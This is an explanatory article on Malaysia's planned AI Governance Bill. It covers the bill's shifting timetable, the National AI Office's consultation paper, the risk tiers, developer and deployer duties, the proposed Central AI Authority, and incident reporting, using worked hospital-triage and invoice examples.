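# Malaysia's planned AI Governance Bill

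## The announcement, the National AI Office and the timetable

The AI Governance Bill is a planned Malaysian law that would set common rules for artificial intelligence (AI) across all sectors, and would be the country's first law devoted to AI. The Ministry of Digital, under its minister Gobind Singh Deo, is preparing the bill. Its design is risk-based, so the more harm an AI system could do, the more the law would require of the people who build and use it.

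The Bill had not been tabled in Parliament as of the latest reports. The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reports that on 5 October 2026 the minister expected to table it, or formally present it for debate and a vote, early in 2027. On 24 November he told Parliament that the Bill "would" introduce a system for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). The government has not published the Bill's text. The fullest official account is a consultation paper of 10 July 2026 from the National AI Office (NAIO), which is under the ministry. The paper's proposals are not binding, and the final text may omit them.

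### From voluntary guidelines to a bill

Malaysia already has National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics, which the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation published in September 2024. They encourage developers and deployers (roughly, those who build AI systems and those who put them to use) to adopt seven principles, including fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy protection. As the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026) explained, the guidelines are non-binding, so a regulator has nothing to enforce when a company ignores them. Gobind therefore overstated their force in a written parliamentary reply in about August 2025, reported by The Sun, when he described them as principles that developers and users must observe.

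According to the firm's summary of the consultation paper, NAIO's case for a statute begins with how quickly Malaysian industries have adopted AI. Binding rules exist only for individual sectors, and NAIO saw a risk that they would become fragmented and inconsistent. A bank and a hospital using similar software could face quite different requirements. The law minister, Azalina Othman Said, had said in mid-2025 that Malaysia had no law aimed specifically at AI. She wrote to Gobind proposing that her legal affairs division and his ministry meet to discuss drafting one.

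The Bill is part of a wider revision of the law. In November 2025 Gobind told Parliament that the government was reviewing the Evidence Act 1950 and the Contracts Act 1950 to fit new technology, while the National Cyber Security Agency drafted a Cybercrime Bill to replace the Computer Crimes Act 1997.

A government bill in Malaysia normally begins in the responsible ministry, which settles the policy and consults other ministries. The Cabinet must approve it, and the Attorney General's Chambers, the government's legal office, drafts or vets the text. A minister then tables the bill in the Dewan Rakyat, the elected lower house. If both houses pass it, it needs royal assent and publication in the official gazette, and the government can set a later date for the law's duties to begin. In February 2026, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim promised that a parliamentary select committee would also scrutinise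 the AI bill so that nothing would be overlooked (Malay Mail, 2026).

Haizan (2026) reported on 21 July, in *Kerajaan Bakal Bentang RUU AI, Fahmi Mahu Teknologi Berkembang Tanpa Jejas Keselamatan*, that the government would table the Bill once it had finished consulting ministries, agencies and the Cabinet, according to the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil. Fahmi said the drafting would follow the approach the government had used for its recent Online Safety Act.

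### The National AI Office and AI Malaysia

The Cabinet approved the creation of NAIO on 28 August 2024, and Anwar launched it on 12 December. According to its founding announcement, MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Launches National AI Office (NAIO)* (2024), its remit covered the research, adoption and commercialisation of AI as well as governance. NAIO therefore had to promote the technology while helping to write the rules for it.

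NAIO also lacked a permanent home. MyDIGITAL Corporation, a government body that coordinates digital policy, was to guide it within its first year. On 8 June 2026, eighteen months after the launch, *NAIO Set To Be Officially Institutionalised On July 28* (2026), a report by the national news agency Bernama, described NAIO as still operating under MyDIGITAL's "incubation". This probably explains why MyDIGITAL, and not NAIO, advertised for consultants to work on the Bill that spring. NAIO's role was to hold talks with industry, develop the Bill for the ministry and publish the consultation paper.

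On 28 July 2026 Anwar launched NAIO's successor, AI Malaysia Berhad ("Berhad" marks a limited company). AI Malaysia's *FAQ* describes NAIO as the incubation office and the company as the permanent national lead agency for AI, still under the Ministry of Digital. Besides governance and "assurance", the company handles national strategy, delivery of the National AI Action Plan 2026–2030, international partnerships and skills development. Gobind had said that the change would give the office authority to oversee and coordinate AI affairs. A ministry can assign coordination to a company, but powers to investigate other firms or order them to act would have to come from a statute.

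The last responsibility AI Malaysia lists is the Malaysia AI Safety Institute (MY-AISafe), but Gobind told Parliament on 24 November that the government was still developing it. He said the institute would carry out research, testing and assessments of safety risks, and develop evaluation methods and safety standards for the sectors that need them. He presented the institute as separate from the legislation, so it can start work whether or not the Bill passes.

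### The announced dates

Ramlan (2025) reported in *Govt to table AI regulatory framework by second half next year* that the minister, Gobind, told a press conference in Kuala Lumpur on 3 July 2025 that he hoped to bring legislation to Parliament by the second half of 2026. His ministry was waiting for a report that the Cabinet would use to choose an approach, and he had not settled "whether it is going to be through legislation, regulations, or mere standards".

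Six weeks later, at the ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit, he sorted AI products into four groups by the governance they need, according to Warta Oriental (2025), which drew on the newspaper *Utusan Malaysia*. ASEAN (2025) had scheduled the summit for 12 and 13 August. He said the first group needs no governance, the second needs technical standards, and the third needs both standards and regulations for its particular sector. Only the fourth, chiefly products that affect national security, needs provisions in an Act. He added that he had received a first draft of the Bill and that his ministry had asked for further study to strengthen it.

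The Star's *Digital Ministry targets tabling AI law late next year* (2025) reported in October that the ministry aimed to table the bill in late 2026. Bernama's *Digital Ministry Drafting AI Governance Bill To Combat Deepfakes* (2026) reported that tabling was expected that year. The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026) was the first of these reports to extend the timetable beyond 2026, to the first quarter of 2027.

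| Date of statement | Expected tabling | State of the work at the time | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2025 | Second half of 2026 | Ministry awaiting a report; form of regulation undecided | Ramlan |
| August 2025 | Mid-2026 | First draft with the minister; more study requested | Warta Oriental |
| 9 October 2025 | Late 2026 | Ministry forming a task force to oversee drafting | The Star |
| 24 November 2025 | No date in the reports; wider framework due at Cabinet in June 2026 | Drafting "nearly complete" | The Star and Bernama |
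| 9 February 2026 | During 2026 | Ministry drafting | Bernama |
| 10 September 2026 | That quarter, or the first quarter of 2027 at the latest | Ministry drafting | The Star |
| 5 October 2026 | Early 2027 | Safeguards for high-risk systems announced | The Star |

The evidence is weak for the August entry, which appears to show a date brought forward and then abandoned. The report gave mid-2026 for the tabling, but it quoted the minister only as hoping for important developments in AI governance by then. Without that entry, the target dates are fairly steady. Gobind and his ministry aimed for the second half of 2026 for more than a year, then delayed the tabling by a few months. The September statement had already made a delay likely, because the ministry was still drafting the bill with less than three weeks of "this quarter" left.

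### The "nearly complete" draft

The statements about how far the drafting had got are much harder to reconcile than the dates. On 24 November 2025, Gobind answered several questions about AI in the Dewan Rakyat. The Star's *Bill to regulate AI risks nearly complete, says Gobind* (2025) paraphrased him as saying that the drafting was "nearly complete", but quoted him directly as saying that the Bill "is being formulated".

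Bernama's *AI Legislative Framework To Be Presented To Cabinet In June 2026* (2025) covered the same day's answers but did not mention a nearly finished Bill. It reported that Gobind hoped to take a "framework" to the Cabinet the following June, including "the legislative structure and the agencies required for enforcement and regulation". The framework's four components closely match the groups he had described in August: matters that need no legislation, matters for standards, matters for regulations, and matters that require a specific law. The Bill belongs to the last group. Gobind also mentioned an AI Act Development Committee, which the government had set up to draft laws against the misuse of AI.

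The Bill was unlikely to be close to final, because it is meant to give agencies their powers and the Cabinet had yet to consider which agencies would enforce the rules. AmCham Malaysia's *Malaysia to Introduce Comprehensive Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the American chamber of commerce, reconciles the reports differently, treating the Bill as almost done and the larger framework as still to come.

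The minister's later remarks suggest he did not mean that the framework was nearly complete. On 8 June 2026, the month the framework was due at the Cabinet, he said that a department in NAIO was "looking at drafting the framework". No Cabinet decision on it was reported that month.

Reports about the Bill itself also indicate that it was not close to completion in early 2026. On 20 January, the deputy minister, Wilson Ugak Kumbong, told the Dewan Rakyat about its contents. Bernama's *AI Governance Bill To Introduce Statutory Duty Of Care For Implementing Parties* (2026) described it as "currently being drafted", which could describe a draft in its last weeks. But on 24 February, Anwar told the house that the Bill was "at an early stage of drafting at the ministerial level", as quoted in Twentytwo13's *Existing Copyright Act to be enforced alongside new AI Governance Bill*, and that consultation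 with others would follow.

MyDIGITAL's *Request for Proposal (RFP): The Development of the AI Governance Bill* invited firms to provide "end-to-end" support. Interested firms had to register and sign a non-disclosure agreement by 27 March 2026 to receive the full document, and to submit proposals by 14 April. The work was to begin before drafting, with the winning firm advising on basic concepts and regulatory approaches, comparing other countries' laws and searching Malaysian statutes for gaps. The firm would then help the ministry and the drafting authorities prepare the draft Bill, and design and run the consultation. It would also study whether the scheme was practical, and had to engage a qualified law firm for legal opinions. MyDIGITAL wanted a team leader with at least ten to fifteen years in legal policy or legislative drafting. Even a firm appointed on the day proposals closed would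 have had only about eleven weeks before the framework was due at the Cabinet at the end of June.

By the summer, descriptions of the Bill's progress conflicted openly. On 24 June Gobind told the Dewan Rakyat that incident reporting was among the mechanisms "being explored", and that the government was considering a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which developers can test systems before wider release. Bernama's *AI Governance Bill To Ensure Human, Organisational Accountability* (2026) added that the government would keep refining the Bill. On 21 July Fahmi said that the government was finalising it. A week later the Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, twice commended NAIO for consulting "at the pre-drafting stage". The BSA is an outsider, and as a lobby that wants changes it has a reason to treat the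 text as unwritten. Still, NAIO was then asking the public how to define "AI", "developer" and "deployer". With those definitions open, the text was not close to final in July 2026, and is unlikely to have been eight months earlier.

Most plausibly, the ministry did have a working draft. Gobind had received one by August 2025 and spoke that summer of refining it. "Nearly complete" may have described that draft fairly, and the ministry then reopened or largely replaced it. The phrase is poor evidence that a legal text was ever almost ready for Parliament, and is a reason to treat later reports of a Bill in its final stages with some caution.

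### The July 2026 consultation

NAIO had been talking to industry since at least August 2025. It opened the consultation to the public on 10 July 2026, when it released the consultation paper and the ministry issued a statement. MLex's *Malaysia launches consultation on AI governance bill* (2026) summarised the statement as saying that the ministry had begun engaging stakeholders ahead of a nationwide public round, and that the Bill would govern AI systems, leaving AI-generated content to existing laws. Anyone could comment through an online form until 5 p.m. on 31 July, which gave the public three weeks, a short time for a law meant to cover every sector.

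The consultation paper had six parts: the Bill's scope, a governance structure with a new Central AI Authority, a set of principles, a risk framework, incident reporting and the sandbox. NAIO attached questions to each. The law firm Skrine listed the parts in an alert that AmCham Malaysia republished as *Public Consultation Paper Issued for Proposed Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Bill* (2026).

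Many of the questions listed by Rahmat Lim & Partners were about current practice. NAIO asked how organisations identify and manage AI risks, handle incidents internally and deal with several regulators at once, and whether they already take part in sandboxes. Other questions left parts of the design open. Respondents could propose exemptions for a sector or a use, further principles or categories of risk, safeguards on the new authority, and the powers that existing regulators should hold in their own sectors. NAIO also asked what information incident reports should contain and which foreign or international standards it should follow. The firm's list contains no questions about penalties or how long companies would have to prepare.

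BSA raised the issue of preparation time without being asked. It argued that the paper leaves the working detail of the principles to later regulations, codes, standards and guidelines, so much of the law's practical effect depends on documents nobody outside government has seen. It therefore asked for another public consultation, on the text of the Bill, before the minister tables it. It also wanted the Act to require the authorities to consult affected parties before issuing or revising binding instruments.

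BSA asked for a transition of at least 12 to 18 months, starting when the government publishes the relevant implementing instruments, which may be well after Parliament passes the Act. If Gobind tabled the Bill in early 2027 and the instruments followed later that year, companies would have until at least 2028 to comply. BSA also asked for "grandfathering", meaning protection for AI systems and contracts that complied with the law in force when the Bill was enacted. The case for a second consultation is strong regardless of who asks for it, because people cannot test the wording of a duty by commenting on general principles for three weeks. Grandfathering mainly helps companies that already have products in use, including BSA's members, and a generous version could exempt the systems Malaysians now use from the new rules for years.

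NAIO opened the consultation, but AI Malaysia replaced it three days before the consultation closed. BSA's letter, addressed to NAIO, is dated the day of the changeover. *National AI Office opened consultation on AI Governance Bill including testing requirements* (2026), an entry in the tracker Digital Policy Alert, lists the responses as being processed from 31 July. By 10 September the ministry was drafting again. Another public consultation would have to take place after that drafting ends and before a tabling in early 2027. If the ministry doesn't hold one, the select committee that Anwar promised may be the only place where outsiders can argue over the bill's wording before the Dewan Rakyat debates it.

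## What the Bill would cover and how it would sort AI systems by risk

Under the approach in NAIO's consultation paper, a company would first check whether it has an AI system, whether that system has a link to Malaysia and whether an exemption applies. It would next work out its own role, and then the system's level of risk.

### Which systems the Bill would reach

NAIO describes AI as "a functional capability or a set of methods" that lets a system do things resembling human thought. The paper's examples include learning, prediction, perception, language processing and decision support, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners. An AI system is the working product that has this capability, whether it stands alone, is built into other software or runs on a remote server that customers reach over the internet. The Bill would regulate the system throughout its "lifecycle", from early development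 to withdrawal.

Resemblance to human thought is a loose test. Payroll software that applies fixed overtime rules does work that clerks once had to reason through, and a cautious lawyer might call it decision support. BSA, the software industry's trade association, asked NAIO to adopt the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, which makes it easier to exclude software that only follows rules a person wrote. BSA adds that regulators elsewhere, including the EU's, already refer to it. BSA's argument is good, and the change would have few drawbacks for Malaysia.

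Any one of three links to Malaysia would bring a system under the Bill:

- a company places it on the Malaysian market or puts it into service there;
- someone designs, develops or uses it in Malaysia;
- a deployer established in Malaysia uses it, wherever the servers are.

The Bill would cover AI systems developed in Malaysia, so a start-up in Penang that sells only to customers in Japan would still be covered. The Bill also seems to cover systems that Malaysian companies deploy in other countries. Baker McKenzie, an international law firm, thinks this breadth is probably intentional. Access Partnership, a consultancy, expects the rules to reach foreign AI companies and cloud services, and perhaps data centres and semiconductors (*Malaysia’s proposed AI Governance Bill*, 2026). Semiconductors seem unlikely to be covered, since the Bill would regulate AI systems and not the hardware they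 run on.

Without this reach beyond Malaysia, a company could avoid the law by renting a server in another country. But the law would still be harder to enforce against a developer with no staff or property in Malaysia. The law firm Edwin Lee and Partners raised this gap in its submission and said that addressing it required a mechanism for international cooperation, according to CyberPeace's *Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming. Here's What's Actually in It*.

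NAIO proposes two exemptions, one for people who use AI in their private or home lives and the other for systems that solely serve the country's defence or security. Ainuddin Wahid Abdul Wahab, a professor at Universiti Malaya's cybersecurity research centre, CSNET, sees little risk in personal use but wants the exemptions defined narrowly (CSNET, 2026). The word "solely" partly narrows the second exemption, since a camera system used by both an army and a shopping centre would stay within the Bill. A larger question is whether "security" includes ordinary policing. If it does, some of the most intrusive uses of AI could fall outside the law.

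The Bill also needs to specify who is covered by the exemption for personal use. A teenager who talks to a chatbot at home is using it personally. But according to Xinhua, Gobind told Parliament in November that the government was developing mandatory response mechanisms for risks that include children's emotional dependence on AI companions. If those mechanisms are to rest on the Bill, the exemption has to cover the teenager but not the company that offers the chatbot.

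### Developers and deployers

The paper defines a developer as any person or organisation that materially shapes a system's capabilities, performance, limits or potential risks. This includes companies that train a model, as well as those that adapt it for a particular use, build it into a larger system or modify it later. A deployer puts the system into operation in the real world and decides whether, where, how and under what conditions to use it. One company can be both, and its accountability would depend on how much control it has at each stage.

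Gobind gave the reasoning behind this in June 2026. He told the Dewan Rakyat that AI has no legal personality, so responsibility must fall on the people and organisations that "develop, provide, operate, or use" a system, according to Bernama. That is true, but the difficulty is in dividing responsibility among several companies that worked on the same system. His list also includes those who "provide" AI, while the paper has only two roles. A reseller that neither changes a system nor decides how customers use it may fit neither role.

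His better argument for defining developers broadly was that a safe system can become risky when someone modifies it, connects it to other systems or uses it on a different group of people than its makers intended. A law that covered only the original maker would not address those risks.

BSA objects that the definition of a developer covers companies with very different levels of control over a system and knowledge of it. Both a shop that builds a licensed chatbot into its website and the laboratory that trained the underlying model would be developers. BSA would limit the role to companies that design a system specifically for high-risk use, substantially modify a high-risk system, or modify an ordinary system so much that it becomes high-risk. Under this proposal, if a deployer put an ordinary system to a high-risk use, the deployer alone would have to manage the risk.

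BSA is right that AI developers and deployers should not have the same duties. NAIO's rule that accountability follows control partly separates those duties, but the Bill would need to turn the rule into specific obligations. BSA's alternative also has a weakness, because a deployer often cannot find out how a model was trained or where it fails. If the law places the whole duty on the deployer, it should at least require the developer to provide that information.

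Companies that handle personal data would also have to work out their role under both the Bill and Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act. CyberPeace compares the Bill's split between developers and deployers to the Act's split between controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, who handle it for them. The categories do not match exactly. A deployer that handles personal data will usually be a controller, but a developer that offers a hosted model might only be a processor.

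### Five principles and the duty of "due regard"

Developers and deployers would have to follow five principles at every level of risk. Human dignity means that people keep meaningful agency and that important decisions remain open to human review. Transparency and explainability apply to systems with material effects, to a degree that suits the context and the people affected. Accountability requires a chain of responsibility that can be traced to identifiable persons. Safety and security require companies to anticipate risks. Data governance requires data to be lawful, secure and fit for its purpose.

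The duty is to have "due regard" to these principles, which Baker McKenzie explains as actively applying them in proportion to the system's nature, context and potential impact. A bank that uses AI to refuse loans would therefore have to do far more to make its system explainable than a florist that uses AI to write captions.

In January 2026 the deputy minister, Wilson Ugak Kumbong, had told the Dewan Rakyat that the Bill would introduce a "statutory duty of care" for those who develop and implement AI systems, Bernama reported. This sounded stronger than due regard. In the ordinary law of negligence, a duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable harm, and a person injured by a breach can sue for compensation. Due regard concerns how a company makes its decisions, so a company could apply all five principles conscientiously and still hurt someone, or ignore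 them without causing harm.

Neither Baker McKenzie nor Rahmat Lim & Partners mentions a duty of care in its summary of the July paper. The ministry may have softened its plan in the intervening months. Wilson is at least as likely to have been using a familiar legal phrase for much the same idea, since he too said that responsibility would depend on a system's risk. He also said that existing laws would deal with AI's negative impacts, which suggests that an injured person would still sue under current negligence law. Any new right to compensation would have to be written into the Bill.

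The codes and standards due to follow the Act could make "due regard" more concrete. According to KPMG (2026), Gobind launched MY-AI Standards, a national platform for developing AI standards, in March 2026, with twelve months to show progress. BSA wants the later rules on explainability to require an explanation of how a system reaches its results, but not detailed disclosure of training data or algorithms. Such an explanation would probably be more useful than detailed disclosure to a customer refused a loan, but it would be much less useful to an expert trying to find out why a system had failed.

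### Four harms and three tiers

NAIO treats risk as the possibility that an AI system will cause harm at some point in its lifecycle. The paper lists four categories of harm: death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of a fundamental liberty under the Federal Constitution, and contravention of any written law. Rahmat Lim & Partners call the list non-exhaustive, so the Bill or later rules could add to it.

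A company would judge a system's risk by how likely and severe the harm would be, how many people it would affect, how long it would last and whether it could be reversed. The company would then classify the system into one of three tiers. Because the risk can change as the system or its use changes, the company would have to reassess it.

| Tier | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1: unacceptable risk | Someone develops or deploys the system with intent to cause harm | Outright ban |
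| 2: high risk | No such intent, but the system creates a risk of harm | Risk assessment, documentation, internal controls, human oversight, monitoring and mitigation |
| 3: low risk | No foreseeable material harm from the AI | Due regard to the principles, good practice and lighter forms of compliance |

Gobind's remarks on 5 October broadly matched the middle row. He said high-risk systems would face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight, The Star reported. The paper does not list every high-risk activity, but Access Partnership reports that it points to clinical care, welfare decisions, employment and critical infrastructure.

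The tests for the two lower tiers may overlap. A system that creates a small risk of trivial harm meets the literal test for Tier 2 because it creates a risk, but it may also meet the test for Tier 3 because the harm is not "material". The factors for judging risk ought to settle such cases, but they don't set a threshold.

### A hospital triage system

Suppose a company abroad trains a model to rank emergency patients by urgency and runs it on its own servers. A vendor in Kuala Lumpur adapts the model using Malaysian patient records and connects it to hospital software. A hospital in Johor Bahru then uses it in its emergency department.

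The ranking is a prediction that supports a decision, so the system that produces it counts as an AI system. The hospital is in Malaysia and uses the system there, so the location of the servers doesn't matter. Neither exemption applies. The foreign company and the vendor are both developers, and the hospital is the deployer. If the hospital's own engineers later change the score at which the system marks a patient as urgent, the hospital probably becomes a developer too. The vendor could also become a deployer if it keeps the power to configure or suspend the live system.

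A wrong ranking could leave someone with a heart attack in the waiting room, where they could die. This harm would be unintended, so the system is not in Tier 1. The likelihood of harm depends on how often the system ranks serious cases too low, and the scale depends on how many patients pass through the department. Death is also irreversible. The system clearly belongs in Tier 2, so someone would have to assess the risks, keep records, monitor the rankings and make sure that a doctor or nurse can overrule them.

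Dividing that work among three organisations is harder. Suppose the vendor adapted the model using only adults' records, and the hospital chose to use it on children. The vendor knew the limits of the data. If it clearly warned the hospital, most of the responsibility should pass to the hospital. Otherwise, the vendor should keep a large share. The foreign company may have known nothing about either decision, but if its original training caused the error, it may be the only one of the three that can find and fix the fault. Under BSA's definition, the foreign company would still be a developer of a high-risk system if it had designed the model for triage. If the vendor had started from a general-purpose model, the foreign company would probably not have the duties of a high-risk developer.

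### An office filing tool

For example, a small firm might use an AI tool to sort its invoices and delete old ones. The tool might delete some that a regulation still requires the firm to keep. The firm is a deployer, the tool is an AI system, and no exemption applies. Deleting those invoices would contravene a written law, a term that in Malaysia normally includes regulations and by-laws as well as Acts. A literal reading of the paper therefore puts the tool in Tier 2, along with the triage system.

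A sensible regulator would put the tool in Tier 3, because the harm is minor and a backup would undo it. But the firm has to classify the tool before any regulator looks at it, and a nervous adviser might tell the firm to complete all the Tier 2 paperwork. BSA makes the same point using laws on how government bodies buy office supplies, which the framework might treat like laws that prevent bodily harm. It wants NAIO to remove the phrase "any written law" or narrow it substantially.

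The category saves the drafters from listing every harm, and it covers new laws as Parliament passes them. It also covers breaches of data protection and consumer law, which the other three categories mostly miss. A private company's hiring tool might reach Tier 2 only through this category, by risking a breach of some other law. The paper points to employment as a high-risk use, but an unfair rejection causes no death or injury, and Malaysian courts have generally applied the constitutional liberties against the state, not private employers.

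Simply deleting the fourth harm would leave a large gap. BSA instead proposes defining harm by effects that are legally or similarly significant for individuals, with a closed list of high-risk uses. Its examples are decisions that give or deny people employment, credit, housing, education, healthcare or insurance. This would catch the unfair hiring tool more reliably than NAIO's four harms do. But it could miss an AI system that controls a power grid, which makes no decisions about individuals but could still endanger thousands of people. Narrowing the fourth harm to laws that protect people's safety, rights or property would solve the problem with the invoices and keep most of the category's usefulness.

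### Intent as the test for a ban

If breaking "any written law" counts as harm, and Tier 1 bans systems intended to cause harm, then a firm that deliberately sets its tool to delete invoices a month before the law allows has a banned AI system. A badly tested triage system that endangers thousands of patients would remain legal, subject to the Tier 2 duties, because nobody intended to hurt them. NAIO surely does not want this outcome, but it follows from the two definitions as the law firms report them.

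BSA opposes the intent test for other reasons. It argues that existing law, such as the Penal Code, already covers people who set out to cause harm, whatever tool they use, and that a ban based on intent could prohibit an entire system because of one person's purpose. BSA would delete the tier. If the tier stays, BSA wants a closed list of specific prohibited practices and protection for developers of general-purpose systems when someone else misuses them.

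Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists banned practices, including certain kinds of social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Its ban on manipulative techniques can apply because of a system's effect on people, even if nobody intended the harm.

An intent test covers malicious uses that drafters have not foreseen, without banning technology that has honest uses. BSA's point about the Penal Code is only partly convincing, because a ban on a system could stop its sale before anyone used it to commit a crime. But intent is hard to prove inside a company, and the worst conduct is often indifference, where a firm learns that its product is hurting people and carries on because the product makes money. A short list of banned practices, with a general ban on systems built to cause serious harm, would address both problems better than an intent test alone.

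### Rules by class of system

The future authority could set requirements by class of AI system, by sector or by domain of deployment, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners. BSA objects to setting them by class. Classes would depend on a system's capabilities and technical characteristics, and the developer would have the main duty. The same language model can summarise meeting notes or advise on a patient's medicine, so a rule for all such models would burden many harmless uses. BSA wants the authority to regulate high-risk uses and keep rules by class for narrow circumstances.

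That approach is better for most systems, and rules by domain of deployment already allow for it. But some faults are in the model itself and affect every customer. If a model can be tricked into revealing private data, neither the hospital nor the florist can repair it. Requiring the developer to test for that weakness would protect both. The authority could reasonably keep rules by class for faults that only a developer can fix.

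Ainuddin told The Star, in remarks that CSNET republished, that modern AI "learns and changes through continuous fine-tuning and third-party plug-ins". This complicates any classification, because an update that the deployer barely notices could move a system into a different class or tier. Covering the whole lifecycle, as proposed, would address this in principle, but the Bill would have to specify which changes require a new assessment.

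### Calls for wider harms

Some critics also find the design too weak. CyberPeace reports that several submissions want a wider list of harms, sharper thresholds for enforcement and clearer rules for foreign developers, and that law firms asked for harsher penalties. This second-hand account names only Edwin Lee and Partners, so it shows that such demands exist but doesn't show how common they are.

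In November 2025, before the paper appeared, the civil society group Sinar Project (2025) argued for a broader basis, urging Malaysia to build human rights standards into AI governance. It cited international protections for free expression, access to information, privacy and participation in public affairs, as well as Malaysia's obligations under the UN convention on discrimination against women. The four harms cover some of these rights better than others. The Federal Constitution includes free speech among its liberties but does not expressly mention privacy, so an invasion of privacy might count as a harm only if it broke another law.

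The July paper's list of legal breaches is narrower than what Anwar had promised. In February 2026 an MP asked him whether Malaysia would adopt risk classes like the EU's. According to Malay Mail, he replied that the proposed law would include a risk and classification framework, and criticised existing AI systems for their tendency to "sideline ethical judgement". He also said Malaysia's approach would strongly emphasise citizens' rights. Under the July paper, a lawful use of AI that humiliates people or makes a child emotionally dependent may cause none of the four listed harms. The principle of human dignity would still apply, but the system would stay in Tier 3 unless it caused one of those harms or the list was extended to cover it.

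## How the rules would be enforced

Companies would place their own AI systems in a risk tier, so someone must check those judgements and step in when a system fails. NAIO proposes a new Central AI Authority, which would share this work with existing regulators such as the central bank.

### The Central AI Authority

The authority's three functions would be safety, investigation and enforcement, and "enablement", which mostly means helping organisations comply. Under the safety function, it would maintain the risk framework, supervise assessments, support testing, develop the incident reporting system and cooperate with other countries on technical matters. Rahmat Lim & Partners report that it could also set mandatory or voluntary requirements according to a system's tier. For example, it might require hospitals to test their triage systems every year, but offer florists only a voluntary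 code on AI-written captions.

Neither this firm nor Baker McKenzie mentions a licence or official approval that a company would need before launching a system. CyberPeace contrasts the proposal with the EU's AI Act, which relies on checks before a high-risk system reaches the market. The Star reported that Gobind announced stricter testing in October. This could add such a check, or it could mean tests that companies run themselves. Under the July design, the authority's strongest powers would mostly apply after an incident.

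The authority would then carry out or coordinate technical fact-finding, which Baker McKenzie describes as determining what happened, identifying the systems and parties involved, and producing findings to support corrective action. It could also issue directions to reduce a risk. A direction might require a hospital to stop using a tool or a vendor to repair it, but neither firm explains what limits directions would have or whether the authority could issue one during an investigation. The Bill should allow temporary directions during investigations, because a faulty system can hurt many people in that time.

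BSA says the authority could also compel companies to produce records, and it fears that investigators would demand source code or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who obtains the weights can run a copy of the model, so a government office that held several companies' weights would attract thieves. BSA wants the statute to set strict confidentiality rules and prevent "routine" disclosure of such material. This request is reasonable and allows for exceptional cases. Investigators can often find out why a system failed from logs, test results and supervised access to the running model, and companies should not be able to use trade secrecy as a reason to refuse to provide those.

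The authority's enablement role would be to provide guidance, templates and training to public bodies, regulators and companies. CyberPeace suggests that small businesses without compliance staff may notice this work more than the enforcement powers. That seems likely, since a clinic with no lawyer can complete a risk assessment from a template more easily than it can write one from scratch.

The choice of enforcement authority appears to be undecided, since no ministerial statement or law firm summary identifies AI Malaysia, NAIO's successor, as the future authority. AI Malaysia is an obvious candidate because it already handles AI governance. But it also promotes rapid AI adoption by companies, so it may hesitate to announce that a popular system is dangerous. Parliament could instead create a separate commission.

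### Bank Negara and other sectoral leads

The authority could appoint existing regulators as "sectoral leads" and delegate specific powers to them. Baker McKenzie reports that a regulator would need sufficient legal authority, technical expertise and governance capacity to be appointed. Each lead would then turn the national rules into guidelines or codes of practice for its sector.

Bank Negara Malaysia, the central bank, is a natural choice for sectoral lead in finance. It already supervises banks and insurers, and in 2025 it sought comments on a discussion paper about AI in finance, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Bank Negara Malaysia Issues Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. It could issue a code that defines human oversight for a system that refuses loans, perhaps by requiring a bank officer to review any refusal that a customer disputes. Such a code would affect most of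 the industry. A report by FIDE Forum and the consultancy Accenture found that 71% of Malaysian banks had put at least one AI application into use, according to The Sun's *Coordinated approach to AI governance* (2026).

At that report's launch on 22 June, Gobind said that Bank Negara and other regulators would keep supervising their industries. NAIO "will not take over these roles", he said, but would work with the regulators to set broader guardrails. The consultation paper, published less than three weeks later, only partly matches this. Bank Negara would keep its existing powers, but the new authority would also have investigation powers and would choose which powers to delegate. The Bill would need to specify whose decision prevails if the two disagree about whether a lending system is safe.

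Access Partnership warns that sectoral leads could impose inconsistent obligations on companies that work in several industries. NAIO cited the same fragmentation as a reason for having a Bill. Its answer is the national baseline, which would give every sectoral lead the same principles and risk tiers to start from. That should prevent direct contradictions, but a company selling one document-checking system to banks and hospitals might still have to test it separately to two standards. The authority could reduce this duplication by requiring each sectoral lead to accept another's tests unless it has a good reason to refuse.

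### A near miss in the emergency department

Suppose the triage system in Johor Bahru ranks a woman with chest pain near the bottom of the queue. A nurse sees that she is sweating and calls a doctor, who diagnoses a heart attack and treats her in time, so the system's mistake harms nobody.

It would still count as an AI incident, because NAIO's definition covers any failure, weakness, misuse, unexpected effect or near miss that causes harm or could cause it. The same fault would probably count even if the hospital's engineers had found it in a test, before any patient arrived. BSA points out that the paper sets no threshold of seriousness, and the duty appears to apply at every risk tier. Because breaking any written law counts as harm, even an office tool that nearly deletes a legally required invoice might have to be reported. BSA wants to limit mandatory reporting to high-risk uses and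 to incidents above a defined level of seriousness. Some limit is necessary, or the authority will have to search for serious cases like the heart attack among thousands of reports about minor ones like the invoice. But a limit based only on the harm that occurred would exclude near misses, which give the earliest warning.

The next step is to decide who reports. Baker McKenzie says the duty falls on the parties with control and responsibility, particularly developers and deployers, so the hospital, the vendor in Kuala Lumpur and the foreign company that trained the model might all have to report the same near miss. BSA would give the duty to one party, usually the deployer, with the developer supplying information. The hospital is in the best position to describe what happened to the patient, but the vendor may hear similar complaints from twenty hospitals and be the first to see a pattern.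 The Bill could require deployers to report individual incidents and developers to report faults that affect several customers.

The report should describe:

- the nature of the incident, here a low ranking for a patient who needed urgent care;
- any foreseeable harm, such as death from delayed treatment;
- containment measures, such as telling nurses to check every patient with chest pain themselves;
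- the root cause, where applicable;
- remedial action, such as retraining the model on more women's records.

The hospital could describe the first three on the same night. Finding the root cause might take the vendor weeks, so the missing deadline matters. BSA wants the clock to start when an organisation confirms a reportable incident, rather than when it first suspects one. This would save staff from reporting false alarms in the middle of an emergency, but it would also reward companies for being slow to confirm. A brief early notice followed by a full report would be better.

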